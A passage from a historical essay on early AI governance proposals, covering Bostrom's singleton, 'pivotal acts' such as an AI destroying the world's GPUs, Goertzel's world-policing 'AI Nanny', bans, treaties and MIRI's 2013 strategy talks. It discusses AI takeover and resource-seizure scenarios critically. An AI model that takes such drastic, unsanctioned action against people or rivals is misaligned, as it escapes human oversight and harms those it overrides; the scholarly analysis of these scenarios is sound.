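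Bostrom also thought that if leading scientists came to believe superintelligence was close, intelligence agencies would start watching the people working on it and states would probably nationalise any promising project. Governments could find most of the capable researchers through papers, conferences and online posts. But they would have more trouble preventing all the work, because AI research needed only a personal computer and some of the theory could be done on paper. Officials might also miss the danger or dismiss it as hype. Bostrom kept Yudkowsky's assumption about cheap hardware but no longer treated it as proof that monitoring was hopeless.

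He then gave activists a reason to plan for the small-team scenario even if they thought it improbable. A handful of private citizens can achieve little once governments are fully involved, so they may do the most good by preparing for a future in which governments have not noticed. For example, a group might be able to reduce the risk by 10 percentage points if governments are oblivious, but by only 1 point if they are in charge. It should then prepare for oblivious governments as long as it thinks the probability of that future is more than one in eleven.

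Anyone who reasoned this way could neglect governments while expecting them to decide the outcome, so their neglect would not be evidence of what they believed about AI. But Bostrom also included cases in which early activists influence when states get involved and with what attitude. A group that helps write the first sensible policy may have as much leverage as one that advises a secret laboratory, so his argument also supports some early work on governance.

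Bostrom took cooperation between states seriously but expected it to be difficult. He described the Baruch plan of 1946, in which the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly and put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union could easily have been outvoted. Large scientific collaborations such as the International Space Station were mainly ways to share costs, but in a project with enormous military value, each country might suspect the others of using the shared work in secret projects. Still, Bostrom thought a well-funded joint project could win even without perfect monitoring, because its illegal competitors would have to stay small and hidden.

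*Superintelligence 28*, a 2015 post for an online group that was reading the book, summarises Bostrom's case for cooperation. Projects that race one another sacrifice safety for speed. Working together should slow them down, spread good ideas about safety and lead to fairer outcomes. Agreeing early is easier because nobody knows who will benefit most, but harder because few people yet think the subject matters. Bostrom therefore suggested a modest first step towards coordination before the breakthrough. People would promote a "common good principle", which holds that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

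The same post includes criticism by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. He thought that a highly secretive international project, which Bostrom had considered, made less sense if building AI was a long, incremental process. He also thought that companies and states were already in an AI arms race, and that Bostrom's simple model of a race might not describe it well. For example, companies might pay for safety because customers rewarded it, or because a machine that worked closely with people had to be safe to be useful. Researchers could study Brundage's questions without assuming that a small team would build AI or that it would take off suddenly.

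### Pivotal acts

A permanent singleton may not be necessary. Yudkowsky and his colleagues later wrote about a "pivotal act", a single intervention that stops other people from building an AI that would destroy the world. Yudkowsky's usual example was an AI that destroys the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train most modern AI. In June 2022 he said that this was not his actual plan, only a guide to how powerful the act would have to be. An AI built for one such task would not need to know what humanity wants, so its builders could postpone the problem of extrapolating volition.

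In April 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, had criticised this way of thinking in a post called *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*. He objected to laboratories planning to use AGI to forcibly shut down all other AGI projects, even if they did so without violence. He argued that such a plan does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Rivals who hear of it have good reason to distrust the laboratory and race against it, and colleagues willing to break the rules on this scale will find it hard to trust one another. Critch also argued that the team that builds the first AGI need not stop everyone else itself, because it could show outsiders the danger and leave enforcement to governments.

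That June, Yudkowsky argued that nobody had found an act weak enough for an AI to carry out safely and still powerful enough to prevent a catastrophe. Defenders of pivotal acts can add that governments may ignore even a frightening demonstration, or respond too slowly. These are serious replies, but they do not answer Critch's point about trust. If governments are slow and rivals are reckless, a laboratory that has announced it intends to disable them is in more danger, because they may attack or overtake it first. The replies also leave open who should act. The pre-emptive strike Bostrom described in 2002 would serve much the same purpose, with a coalition of states in charge.

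### Legitimacy, error and abuse of power

A singleton could be illegitimate even if it worked perfectly and its builders were kind, because they would have settled the future of billions of people without asking them. Yudkowsky's method relies on a prediction of what people would want, without getting their consent. A doctor who correctly predicts that a patient will agree to an operation still has to ask. Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", but answered that somebody had to make it and should try to make it fairly. That is reasonable in an emergency, but builders with years to prepare could seek a public mandate first.

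A mandate would not protect anyone from a mistake in the program. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no before the AI acted. He saw that even a good future would contain things that horrified people in the present, so the judge might veto it for the wrong reasons. Mistakes matter more in a singleton than in a state, because a singleton has no neighbours and its mistakes might last forever. Bostrom pointed out that when a state fails, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can copy more successful societies.

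The people in charge might also use a perfectly reliable AI to take over the world. Bostrom warned in 2002 that if a small group controlled the first superintelligence, the future might reflect only that group's peculiar values. Technical progress on control does not reduce this danger and may increase it, because an obedient AI is more useful to a tyrant than one that might turn on him.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explained why people with a decisive advantage often hold back. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the world, partly because a war of conquest would have been appalling. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power from the rest, thirty-five of the sixty may then do the same to the other twenty-five. An AI that acts as a single agent has no fellow conspirators to fear, and its owners would need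 far fewer accomplices than earlier conquerors did.

A pivotal act lowers the risk of error because destroying chips is a much simpler goal than serving humanity. It does less to prevent abuse, since the laboratory would still need a machine that could overpower every rival, and nobody outside could be sure its owners would use it only once.

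## Other early proposals for governing advanced AI, 2000 to 2013

Some people who took advanced AI seriously did not want to leave the outcome to whoever built it first. Between 2000 and 2013, a computer entrepreneur, a judge, two lawyers and several futurists proposed bans, review boards, grants, treaties and a machine to police the world. Their disagreements about how fast AI would take off explain little about what each of them wanted, and their views on whether anyone could detect a forbidden project explain more.

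### Banning dangerous research

Bill Joy, whose call for relinquishment Yudkowsky rejected in 2001, was then Sun Microsystems' chief scientist. He became alarmed in 1998, when Ray Kurzweil told him that people would turn into robots or fuse with them. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves, unlike a bomb, which goes off only once. He thought computers might be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030, and that a robot species would be only a small step further.

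Joy shared two of the beliefs that had led Yudkowsky away from politics. He expected the new technologies to put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups, who would need knowledge but no large facilities or rare materials. He also thought a breakthrough could suddenly lead to uncontrolled self-replication in robots. Yet he wanted society to stop the research, so these beliefs alone do not lead people to neglect governance. Unlike Yudkowsky, he did not expect the first success to protect anyone, and he thought a shield against self-replicating machines would be at least as dangerous as the machines.

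Relinquishment meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy's models were the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which led to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. He admitted that AI would be harder to police. Companies were developing it for profit, so inspectors would need access to trade secrets, and they would have to work online as well as at physical sites. He wanted new intellectual property protections to make this acceptable. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

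The biological convention was a poor precedent because it has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. The chemical convention, which does have inspectors, was a better one. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of the field, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), includes a different objection from the sociologist James Hughes. He argued that no country had given up peaceful biotechnology, such as vaccine research, and that with AGI there would be no clear line between safe and dangerous work. The writer Bill McKibben offered older examples of restraint, including China giving up seafaring in the 1400s and Japan giving up firearms in the 1600s. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that neither example lasted, since China now has a navy and Japan fought in the Second World War.

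John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, thought a ban on AI research was hopeless. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) argued that most non-state groups lack the resources to build a nuclear bomb, whereas AI research "can be done in a garage". He added that there were many routes to AGI and that researchers would probably discover more. He argued that if the United States alone gave up AI, rogue states would only have more incentive to develop it. He thought even a domestic ban would be difficult to enforce, because the research was so easy and the results so profitable.

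A ban is harder to enforce when more groups can afford to break it. Suppose inspectors have a 95 per cent chance of finding any one secret project. If there are three projects, they will find all of them about 86 per cent of the time. If there are a hundred, they will find all of them less than 1 per cent of the time. Joy's ban would therefore have been hardest to enforce in the world he described, where small groups needed only knowledge. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that AGI would be so cheap. They noted that cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even fairly simple surveillance might detect.

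McGinnis also criticized the oath, which he took to be Joy's main means of enforcement. He expected many scientists to refuse it because they did not share Joy's forecast. He also argued that governments would not let their own researchers keep it, that industry would reward people for ignoring it, and that even a conscientious scientist could not tell which discoveries would eventually lead to dangerous AI. The last objection is the most serious. But Joy had proposed the oath alongside inspections, and whistle-blowers are much more useful when they can report to inspectors.

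### Reviewing research before it starts

Richard Posner, an American federal judge, proposed a review board for dangerous research in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). As Sotala and Yampolskiy describe it, a new law would send research projects in dangerous fields to a federal board, which would forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Such a board demands less of a government than a ban, because it can judge projects one at a time. Posner thought dedicated work on the risk from AGI could wait while people gathered more information, but his board could work even if takeoff was fast, since it would rule on each project before the work began. However, it relied on researchers to submit their plans, which a secret team would not do, and it had no power over foreign projects.

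Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wanted boards for AGI research modelled on those that already oversee medical and social research at universities. The new boards could supervise a project, limit its funding or stop it. Universities could have started them easily because they already knew how to run such boards, but a company with its own money could have ignored them.

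In 2013, the lawyer Grant Wilson proposed an international treaty on emerging technologies. Sotala and Yampolskiy called it possibly the most detailed proposal for regulating AGI up to then. If a body of experts agreed that there was a "reasonable level of concern" about AGI or another possibly dangerous line of research, member states would have to regulate the research or even prohibit it temporarily. Wilson also wanted ethical oversight organisations for researchers, monitoring for abuses of dangerous technologies, and some oversight of scientific publications.

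This trigger is the best feature of the plan, because treaties are slow. After years of negotiation, the biological convention came into force three years after states began to sign it, and the chemical convention took four. Under Wilson's scheme, states could negotiate the treaty and bring it into force in advance, without first agreeing that AGI was dangerous. The experts could then respond to new evidence without another negotiation. The treaty could even help with a hard takeoff, if the experts became concerned early enough for states to pass and enforce their laws before it began.

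Much would also have depended on who the experts were. In 2008 and 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, held a panel on the long-term future of AI. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the panel was sceptical overall about the risk from AGI, although it thought more research would be valuable. It proposed no enforceable rules. If Wilson's experts had come from the same community, they would probably have found no reasonable level of concern in 2013, and the treaty would have required no action on AGI, although a standing body could have revised that judgment later.

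States would have had to enforce the treaty on their own researchers, and some would have been reluctant to. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that a single uncooperative country might cause a catastrophe. They added that AI developers who privately thought the rules were a nuisance might follow their wording but not their intent, so persuading governments would not be enough.

### Watching for dangerous projects

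Hughes preferred ordinary regulators to a ban. In 2007 he argued that states should create agencies to regulate AGI, as they had for earlier technologies, and cooperate globally. That September he spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, a year after Hibbard had complained that the event had no speaker in favour of regulating AI. According to an abstract from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he thought machine minds greater than human ones were very likely within fifty years. He wanted governments and cyber-security firms to build on existing networks for tracking computer viruses, and to develop detectors and counter-measures.

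This proposal treats a rogue AI like an outbreak, so it works only if takeoff is slow enough for defenders to notice and respond. Even ordinary computer viruses can spread too quickly for that. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the Slammer worm, which infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

Carl Shulman, a co-author of the Singularity Institute's 2010 statement, wrote about arms control and intelligence explosions in 2009. He thought AI might make an agreement between states easier to enforce, because narrow or early general AIs could search mass surveillance data for signs of more advanced projects. In other work he suggested using machines as inspectors, with unlimited access to a country's secrets but the ability to report only treaty violations. This would remove an obstacle to inspections, which states often refuse for fear of spies. But every party would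 have to trust the machine, and AI would have to become good enough to inspect before an intelligence explosion happened.

Shulman also thought AGI might be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that the economist James Miller feared instead that a country losing the race might think it worth launching a nuclear attack on the country ahead, even if most of its own population died as a result.

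Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who had tried to diagnose the 2003 dispute, wanted to give all enforcement to a machine. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) described an AI about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, connected to surveillance systems worldwide and in control of a huge number of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing technology that threatened its mission, and help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was arbitrary. He expected people to use that time to work out what kind of singularity they wanted.

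His argument had five premises:

1. Nobody can realistically halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People become less able to monitor technology around the world and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would very probably bring about a good singularity.
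5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

In an academic version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), he also allowed for a Nanny that would prevent the singularity forever.

The fourth premise is the weakest. According to GreaterWrong's reference entry *Nanny AI*, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel thought this was implausible, because the Nanny would not rewrite itself into something vastly more intelligent and so would not have to keep its goals stable through such a change. That removes one hard problem, but somebody still has to define those goals well enough for a machine that controls the world, and Goertzel conceded that he had no perfect solution. As a backup, he proposed another goal, to stay open to the possibility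 that it had misunderstood the rest, but he admitted that the Nanny might misunderstand this goal too.

Goertzel also dismissed the worry that the Nanny would seize more resources than it needed. He thought such behaviour came from competition between roughly equal AIs, and the Nanny would have no equals. But a machine ordered to prevent every serious threat for two centuries could obviously use more computers and robots, even without a rival.

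This plan would also have involved governments. Goertzel accepted that either somebody would have to install the Nanny without asking everyone's permission, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more than they did in 2011. He expected cooperation to become easier once leaders understood the dangers. That would make a treaty easier too, though he could reply that people would still be too slow to enforce it. He thought an effort like the Manhattan Project might build the Nanny in a couple of decades. The plan therefore assumed fairly gradual progress and an AI that could stop improving at a chosen level. The Nanny would be useless if someone else's AI had a hard takeoff first.

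### Paying for safe AI

McGinnis wanted the US government to fund friendly AI instead of restricting other AI. He did not think officials knew enough to write clear requirements for a safe design, or even to describe the finished product, so he rejected regulation and doubted that a prize would work. He proposed research grants like those of the National Institutes of Health. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would choose projects that both advanced AI and had suitable safeguards. The programme would start with a modest sum from Congress and grow if it made progress.

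This resembles the selective support that Yudkowsky had favoured in 2001, with the state as the funder. In a footnote, McGinnis agreed with the Singularity Institute that relinquishment was not feasible, but disagreed with its apparent preference for leaving the government out. The main difficulty is still how a funder can recognise a careful project. Peer review is a reasonable answer when experts agree on what good work looks like, but in 2010 few scientists had studied the safety of AGI.

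McGinnis was also too confident that the problem was manageable. He argued that people feared AI because they imagined it with human ambitions, which evolution gave us and a machine need not have. He accepted that an AI might harm people through indifference, but thought programmers could fix this more easily than malevolence by making the AI weigh human values. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought that getting an AI to care about the right things was most of the problem.

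The grants could not restrain a private laboratory or a foreign army. McGinnis hoped the funded AIs would keep a head start in computing power and then help find ways to prevent harm from other AIs. He thought computers might match the brain's capacity between 2025 and 2030, and that a human-level AI would soon surpass people because the methods that had produced it could rapidly improve it. Like Yudkowsky, he therefore wanted a careful project to stay ahead, but he saw no reason for it to do without public money. He also wanted the United States to keep developing military AI, which would give its rivals good reason to speed up.

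### Before and after an "AGI Sputnik"

Five months after the Nanny article, Goertzel and Pitt argued in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that governments were unlikely to stop AGI at any stage. They divided the future into the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik" moment, an achievement that would convince the public and policymakers that useful human-level AI was possible in the short to medium term.

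Before that moment, Goertzel and Pitt argued, a government would have to restrict AI that was already useful. Search engines, trading systems and military logistics all relied on it, and no official would force people back to the search engines of 1997. They also argued that no one could write the rule, since a workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise tests of progress towards AGI without reaching a definite conclusion. They thought it absurd for a government to set an IQ limit for video game characters, and expected hackers to respond by making characters that exceeded it. If one country did slow down, they argued, others would speed up to take its markets.

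Goertzel and Pitt argued that after an AGI Sputnik, everyone would see both the danger and the benefits. Some countries might ban the research while others pressed ahead, and diplomats would negotiate much more slowly than engineers worked. An illegal AI project would also be harder to detect than a nuclear test. Goertzel and Pitt thought there might be time for treaties like those on nuclear weapons, but only if progress stalled after the Sputnik moment. They warned that a failed ban could be worse than none, because it might move the work to rogue states that cared less about ethics.

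Their argument about incentives is strong, but it applies mainly to bans. They concluded too quickly that because a ban would be difficult, government control was unlikely. An agency could license or inspect projects without prohibiting AGI. Their argument about definitions is weaker, because a law does not have to define general intelligence if it can regulate something measurable that dangerous projects need, as Hibbard's draft had done with computing speed.

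Goertzel and Pitt were also building an open-source AGI, OpenCog, and preferred advanced AGI to come sooner rather than later. They therefore had more to lose from regulation than most people, though that does not make them wrong. They hoped to keep the early stages of self-improvement slow by giving AIs a strong motive to consult people. This safeguard was voluntary, so a competitor in a hurry could leave it out.

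### How regulation ranked among the responses

Sotala and Yampolskiy compared these ideas with technical proposals. Sotala worked at MIRI, so their judgments also indicate what people close to the group that wanted to build advanced AI first thought of governance at the end of this period.

| Response to the risk from AGI | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Unreasonable, since it takes great confidence that AGI is remote or harmless, that nobody can do useful work yet, or that human extinction would not matter |
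| Regulate research | Generally worth supporting, though practical obstacles might make it infeasible |
| Relinquish AGI or restrict hardware | Not viable |
| Fund research into safe AGI | The primary solution |
| Confine an AGI, or let it only answer questions | Useful for a cautious team, but does not stop others from building unsafe AGIs |
| Build an AGI Nanny | Promising, but perhaps unworkable |
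| Teach an AGI human values | The most reliable long-term answer, if it can be made to work |

Sotala and Yampolskiy included regulation among their most promising medium-term proposals, whereas Yudkowsky had given it a minus sign in 2001. They pointed out that international rules had worked for many technologies, and they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. But they expected regulation to reduce the risk only somewhat, and they did not know which form would work best.

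Their rejection of relinquishment was too broad. They argued that no general-purpose technology had ever been permanently given up, and applied the same reasoning to limits on hardware, although a temporary limit would not require anyone to give up AI for good. They cited an argument by the writer Gwern Branwen that faster chips depended on a small number of expensive factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. They did not explain why this was wrong, though they noted that Anthony Berglas, who had wanted to outlaw more powerful hardware, had since decided that a ban would not work.

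Sotala and Yampolskiy also warned regulators not to relax if takeoff began slowly. As long as people must do half the work of improving AI, speeding up the other half can at most double the pace, but if people have to do only 1 per cent, the pace can rise as much as a hundredfold. A decade of manageable progress could therefore end abruptly, leaving an agency that had adjusted to the earlier pace unprepared.

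### Why the proposals had little influence

Markoff (2000) called Joy "an unlikely prophet" in a news report when his essay came out, and people were still arguing with it ten years later. But most of the replies rejected it. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which appeared on the Extropians' website that May, criticised Joy for ignoring earlier thinkers and called relinquishment unrealistic. McGinnis used him as the main example of a mistaken policy. Goertzel complained that Joy had few practical suggestions and predicted that China and Russia would treat an American halt as a fantastic opportunity. None of these critics tried to improve the inspections, which were the weakest part of Joy's proposal.

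The other writers seldom built on one another's work. McGinnis cited Joy and the Singularity Institute, but not Hibbard, Posner or Hughes, who had all proposed the kind of regulation he was arguing against. Sotala and Yampolskiy, citing Hibbard's 2005 essay, wrote that he had not gone into much detail about regulation. They did not discuss his 2003 draft, which included a speed threshold and certified chips. The people most interested in the subject had apparently lost track of one of its most concrete proposals within about ten years.

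*AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) found that there was still only "a modest amount of work" on policies for AI risk. It mentioned most of these proposals in a few paragraphs, and described Joy as wanting a complete moratorium on AGI research, which is stronger than what he wrote. It mainly criticized the lack of studies on how governments make policy. A problem usually gets onto the political agenda only if the public finds it intolerable, the state can do something about it, and people accept that the state should. The public did not find a hypothetical machine intolerable in 2004 or 2010, so even a good plan for regulating one was unlikely to get onto the agenda.

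Sotala and Yampolskiy gave a similar reason for thinking regulation unlikely in the near future, namely that mainstream academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. This supports the view that governance was hard to pursue because there was so little AI to govern. The AAAI panel did not ask for regulation either, even though it did not believe a small team would make a sudden breakthrough. The small-team scenario therefore cannot explain why these scientists, or the legislators who might have listened to them, left the subject alone. That scenario mattered more among the futurists, who were almost the only people reading such proposals. Many of them already believed that AI was cheap to build and impossible to police, so they had little reason to work out how a government might police it.

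## What MIRI told its critics in 2013

By 2013 some sympathetic outsiders were asking MIRI to defend its plan. On 27 October Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. He brought Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, then a Stanford biophysicist and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky said the three kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, although he didn't really know what MIRI was doing or why. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, for clarity and privacy, so the quotations may not be exact.

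In April, MIRI (2013) had announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI. It thought FHI and a new centre at Cambridge could do outreach with more prestige than it could.

### "Just go do it"

Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem of Friendly AI and that he did not expect this to change. MIRI's mission was therefore to "just go do it". That meant finding people who could map out the theoretical problems and finding enough money to pay them.

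He had never had much hope of handing "a random AGI project 30 years from now" results that would make its AI safe. He said the first Friendly AI did not have to come from MIRI, but its builders would need to work with far more concern from the start than he saw in any existing project. He thought some parts of an ordinary AI might be reusable, but doubted that anyone could make a finished system Friendly. He was therefore gathering people to do research rather than to influence others.

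But if safety has to be built in from the start, anyone who wants to influence the builders has to reach them early. Steinhardt pointed out that the more technical work people do on safety, the later a project can add it. Building it in from the ground up takes the least technical work, "but at the cost of much more outreach". Yudkowsky's view of AI design was thus a reason to do more persuasion, unless a group that already agreed with him was going to build the AI. Thirty years was probably only an illustration, but he had also said that a political movement needs about that long.

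Muehlhauser had different reasons for choosing technical work. He said his expectations were spread over more possible developments than Yudkowsky's, but he agreed that nobody else would make technical progress. He also thought that only trying to design a Friendly AI could answer some strategic questions, such as how many designs close to a Friendly one would be worse than an AI that merely turned everything into paperclips. In his view, technical problems attracted abler people, who could then think about strategy too, and he was starting a group to read a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Technical problems also got more attention from academics. The Fields Medal-winning mathematician Timothy Gowers had commented on one of MIRI's draft results within hours.

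Almost all of these reasons would still apply if large companies built AGI gradually and in public, so Muehlhauser's account suggests that the small-team scenario was not the only cause of the neglect. He added that other groups had taken over much of MIRI's earlier work, and he listed strategy research, community-building and rationality training, but not dealing with governments.

### Who would build advanced AI

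Amodei asked the others to imagine that somebody, probably Google and "maybe within 10 or 20 years", had built a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex. Google would sell it to customers, who would use it to fly planes and steer robots. Amodei was forecasting one component, not AGI, and wanted to know whether Yudkowsky would use it in a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was happy to use it if it was a well-understood learning algorithm that made no decisions about what to do. He was much more nervous about an opaque mass of evolving programs.

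In Amodei's example, a well-known company develops AI in pieces, and outsiders can test each piece before anyone assembles them into a mind. He also thought an AI with badly flawed goals might often fail to work, which would give companies their own reasons to fix it. Yudkowsky replied that although a safe AI has to work, a working AI may still be unsafe. But he had a weaker sense than his critics of where the field was going and what companies were likely to build. When he said that neural networks had "lost", Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky answered that the newer kind was less mysterious than the old.

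If Google or a similar company was going to build advanced AI, the people to persuade were the researchers it would hire. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to spend more time with people in Steinhardt's field, convincing them that the danger was real and that they should be careful and work on it. He thought the problem was too hard for a team that Yudkowsky had trained himself, and needed a whole academic field, like string theory. This puzzled Muehlhauser, who already saw engaging academics as much of his job. He thought he and Karnofsky disagreed more about secrecy, since somebody could use knowledge of how to build a Friendly AI to build an unsafe one.

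Yudkowsky said he would find Karnofsky's plan more attractive if he could picture how everyone could know how to build a Friendly AI when nobody had known how to build AGI five years earlier. This was his most direct appeal to the first-mover effect in the conversation, and it is a good objection to relying on an open research field alone.

### What they said about governments

Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed not to do certain things with it until they were ready, and that this often involved "the government taking control of the technology". Yudkowsky said "Yeah" and moved on to whether he believed he was special. He never explained why governments could not do this with AI, although doing so would have removed the difficulty he had just raised.

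In making his point about being special, he said that if the US National Security Agency turned out to have a Friendly AI project far ahead of MIRI's, he would conclude that he had been wrong to think nobody was working on the problem. He had planned in 2000 how to evade regulators, but here he discussed a secret government project without any sign of hostility, which suggests that dislike of the state had become a smaller part of his thinking.

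Near the end, Karnofsky returned to the subject, saying that it was not hard to get powerful people's support once a technology could have military or national security implications. Yudkowsky brought up Leo Szilard, the physicist who arranged for Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Roosevelt had paid attention, which Yudkowsky thought "totally wouldn't happen nowadays". He ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and Friendly AI. He thought governments could understand only the first three. He said AI's leading figures might get $100 million for a project against terrorists, but he doubted that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians.

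Karnofsky strongly disagreed. Amodei said that the geneticist George Church had written to President Obama and got $100 million, then admitted that Church had done much more than write one letter. Amodei also believed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had for a time declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns. The DARPA example was the most relevant anyone gave because the officials had held back, whereas Church had asked for money and Szilard's warning led the United States to build the bomb. A similar letter about AI, if it had succeeded, might well have started the race that MIRI feared.

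Nobody in the room proposed a law, an agency or a treaty. Yudkowsky estimated that an AI with no goals of its own would take fifty years longer to develop than a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser remarked that many slower and safer approaches would be available if they could "convince the whole world to stop building AI", but nobody pursued the idea.

They also missed an opportunity when Yudkowsky complained that AI developers put performance first and understanding second. He had once suggested, hypothetically, that a bank's opaque lending program might reject black applicants even though it was forbidden to look at race. Something very similar had since happened. Yudkowsky said the builders had not prioritized letting people check that loans were made fairly. A legislature could have made this a priority by requiring lenders to explain their decisions. Such a law would have given companies a reason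 to build systems that people could inspect, though it would not have produced a Friendly AI. Whether companies would build such systems was one of the main points in dispute that day.

### Strategic questions in 2012

Muehlhauser, at least, had thought to ask about governments. In *AI risk & opportunity*, a series of posts on LessWrong, Muehlhauser (2012) collected questions that a strategy for AI would have to answer and asked readers which were most important and tractable. The opening post, *AI Risk and Opportunity*, asked how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race and how people worried about extinction should interact with governments and companies. It also listed questions from a 2011 workshop, including how difficult it would be to stabilise the world so that work on Friendly AI could proceed slowly, and whether the research could be done on a settlement at sea.

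Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, answered many of these in the comments. To reduce the risk of a race, he suggested that AI companies own shares in one another and that investment funds require the companies to disclose their AI work. He thought that attempts to stop dangerous AI would probably fail, but that companies might accept useful advice on making their AI safer. He was less selective about whom to approach, writing that "beggars can't be choosers", and he wanted donors to help put researchers in touch with policy-makers. Armstrong was as worried about AI as people at the Singularity Institute, but he looked for other options because he doubted that anyone could finish a Friendly AI in time. This suggests that confidence in the Friendly AI strategy had discouraged people from looking.

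The series had five more parts, none of them about governments. They covered the history of the subject, early arguments, open questions, probability trees and enhancing human intelligence.

### The 2013 study of policy-makers

The following year MIRI tried to find out whether its low opinion of politicians was justified. It asked Jonah Sinick to examine how policy-makers had handled earlier problems, and promised in advance to publish the whole email exchange. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) summarised the first results that September. Sinick and Muehlhauser judged each case by how far it shared six features that they expected AGI to have:

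1. It becomes a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time.
2. The world has very little experience with it.
3. A good outcome may require difficult global coordination.
4. Preparing may take a lot of careful work in advance.
5. Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve the problem.
6. Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit everyone.

| Case | Finding |
|---|---|
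| Climate change | A poor comparison. The harm falls mostly on poor people, so policy-makers have less at stake personally. |
| 2008 financial crisis | The most useful comparison, and a small reason for concern. |
| Geomagnetic storms | Too small. Even the highest estimate comes to $1.5 trillion over 50 years, against about $13 trillion that the financial crisis cost Americans. |
| Eradication of smallpox | A success, but only somewhat similar. The disease was ancient, and several countries had already eliminated it. |
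| Cuban missile crisis | Leaders made many poor decisions although their own lives were at risk. Sinick looked at this only briefly. |
| Chemicals that damage the ozone layer | Possibly a global risk that governments dealt with surprisingly quickly. It needed more study. |
| Cyberwarfare | Experts disagreed too much for a quick verdict. |

The financial crisis impressed Sinick because powerful people failed to prevent it even though it hurt them too. Senior officials had been overconfident and had ignored warnings from Brooksley Born, a financial regulator. Some risks went unaddressed because no agency was responsible for them. Sinick called this "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal with AI successfully. He based his account on a single book, by the economist Alan Blinder.

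MIRI warned that it could not yet draw confident conclusions, and the choice of cases is one reason to agree. Financial crises that regulators prevent are much harder to find than the famous ones they fail to prevent. The study looked only briefly at the most promising success, the protection of the ozone layer. Muehlhauser had commissioned the study partly to test MIRI's assumptions, and in MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) he admitted that it had made only "small steps" towards a good test.

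A clearer result would not have justified neglecting governance either. The study assessed how well policy-makers would do, but not how much help would improve their performance. If officials ignored financial risks because no agency was responsible for them, one obvious remedy is to make an agency responsible for AI. The study also cannot explain MIRI's strategy, because MIRI had announced its move to mathematics five months earlier. Yudkowsky did not mention the study in October when he argued that politicians would not understand.

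### Pessimism, staff and the scenario

Yudkowsky's low expectations were still a cause of the neglect. Most of his arguments about politicians concerned how hard Friendly AI is to understand, and would apply equally to a slow takeoff by a large company. But he was almost as pessimistic about academics and AI developers, and he had no settled theory of why they all did so badly. In January 2014, according to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), he told Karnofsky that society had somehow got worse at handling strange emergencies. Karnofsky pointed to the institutions now existing to deal with unexpected problems. Yudkowsky agreed that he would have expected improvement, but asked whether there was any evidence of it.

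He told his critics in October that he would be "much more optimistic" about civilisation if he expected AI disasters of gradually increasing size that people could plot on neat charts. He did not expect any such warnings before an AI began to improve itself rapidly. His low expectations of politicians therefore rested partly on his belief in a hard takeoff, which would leave governments too little time to learn.

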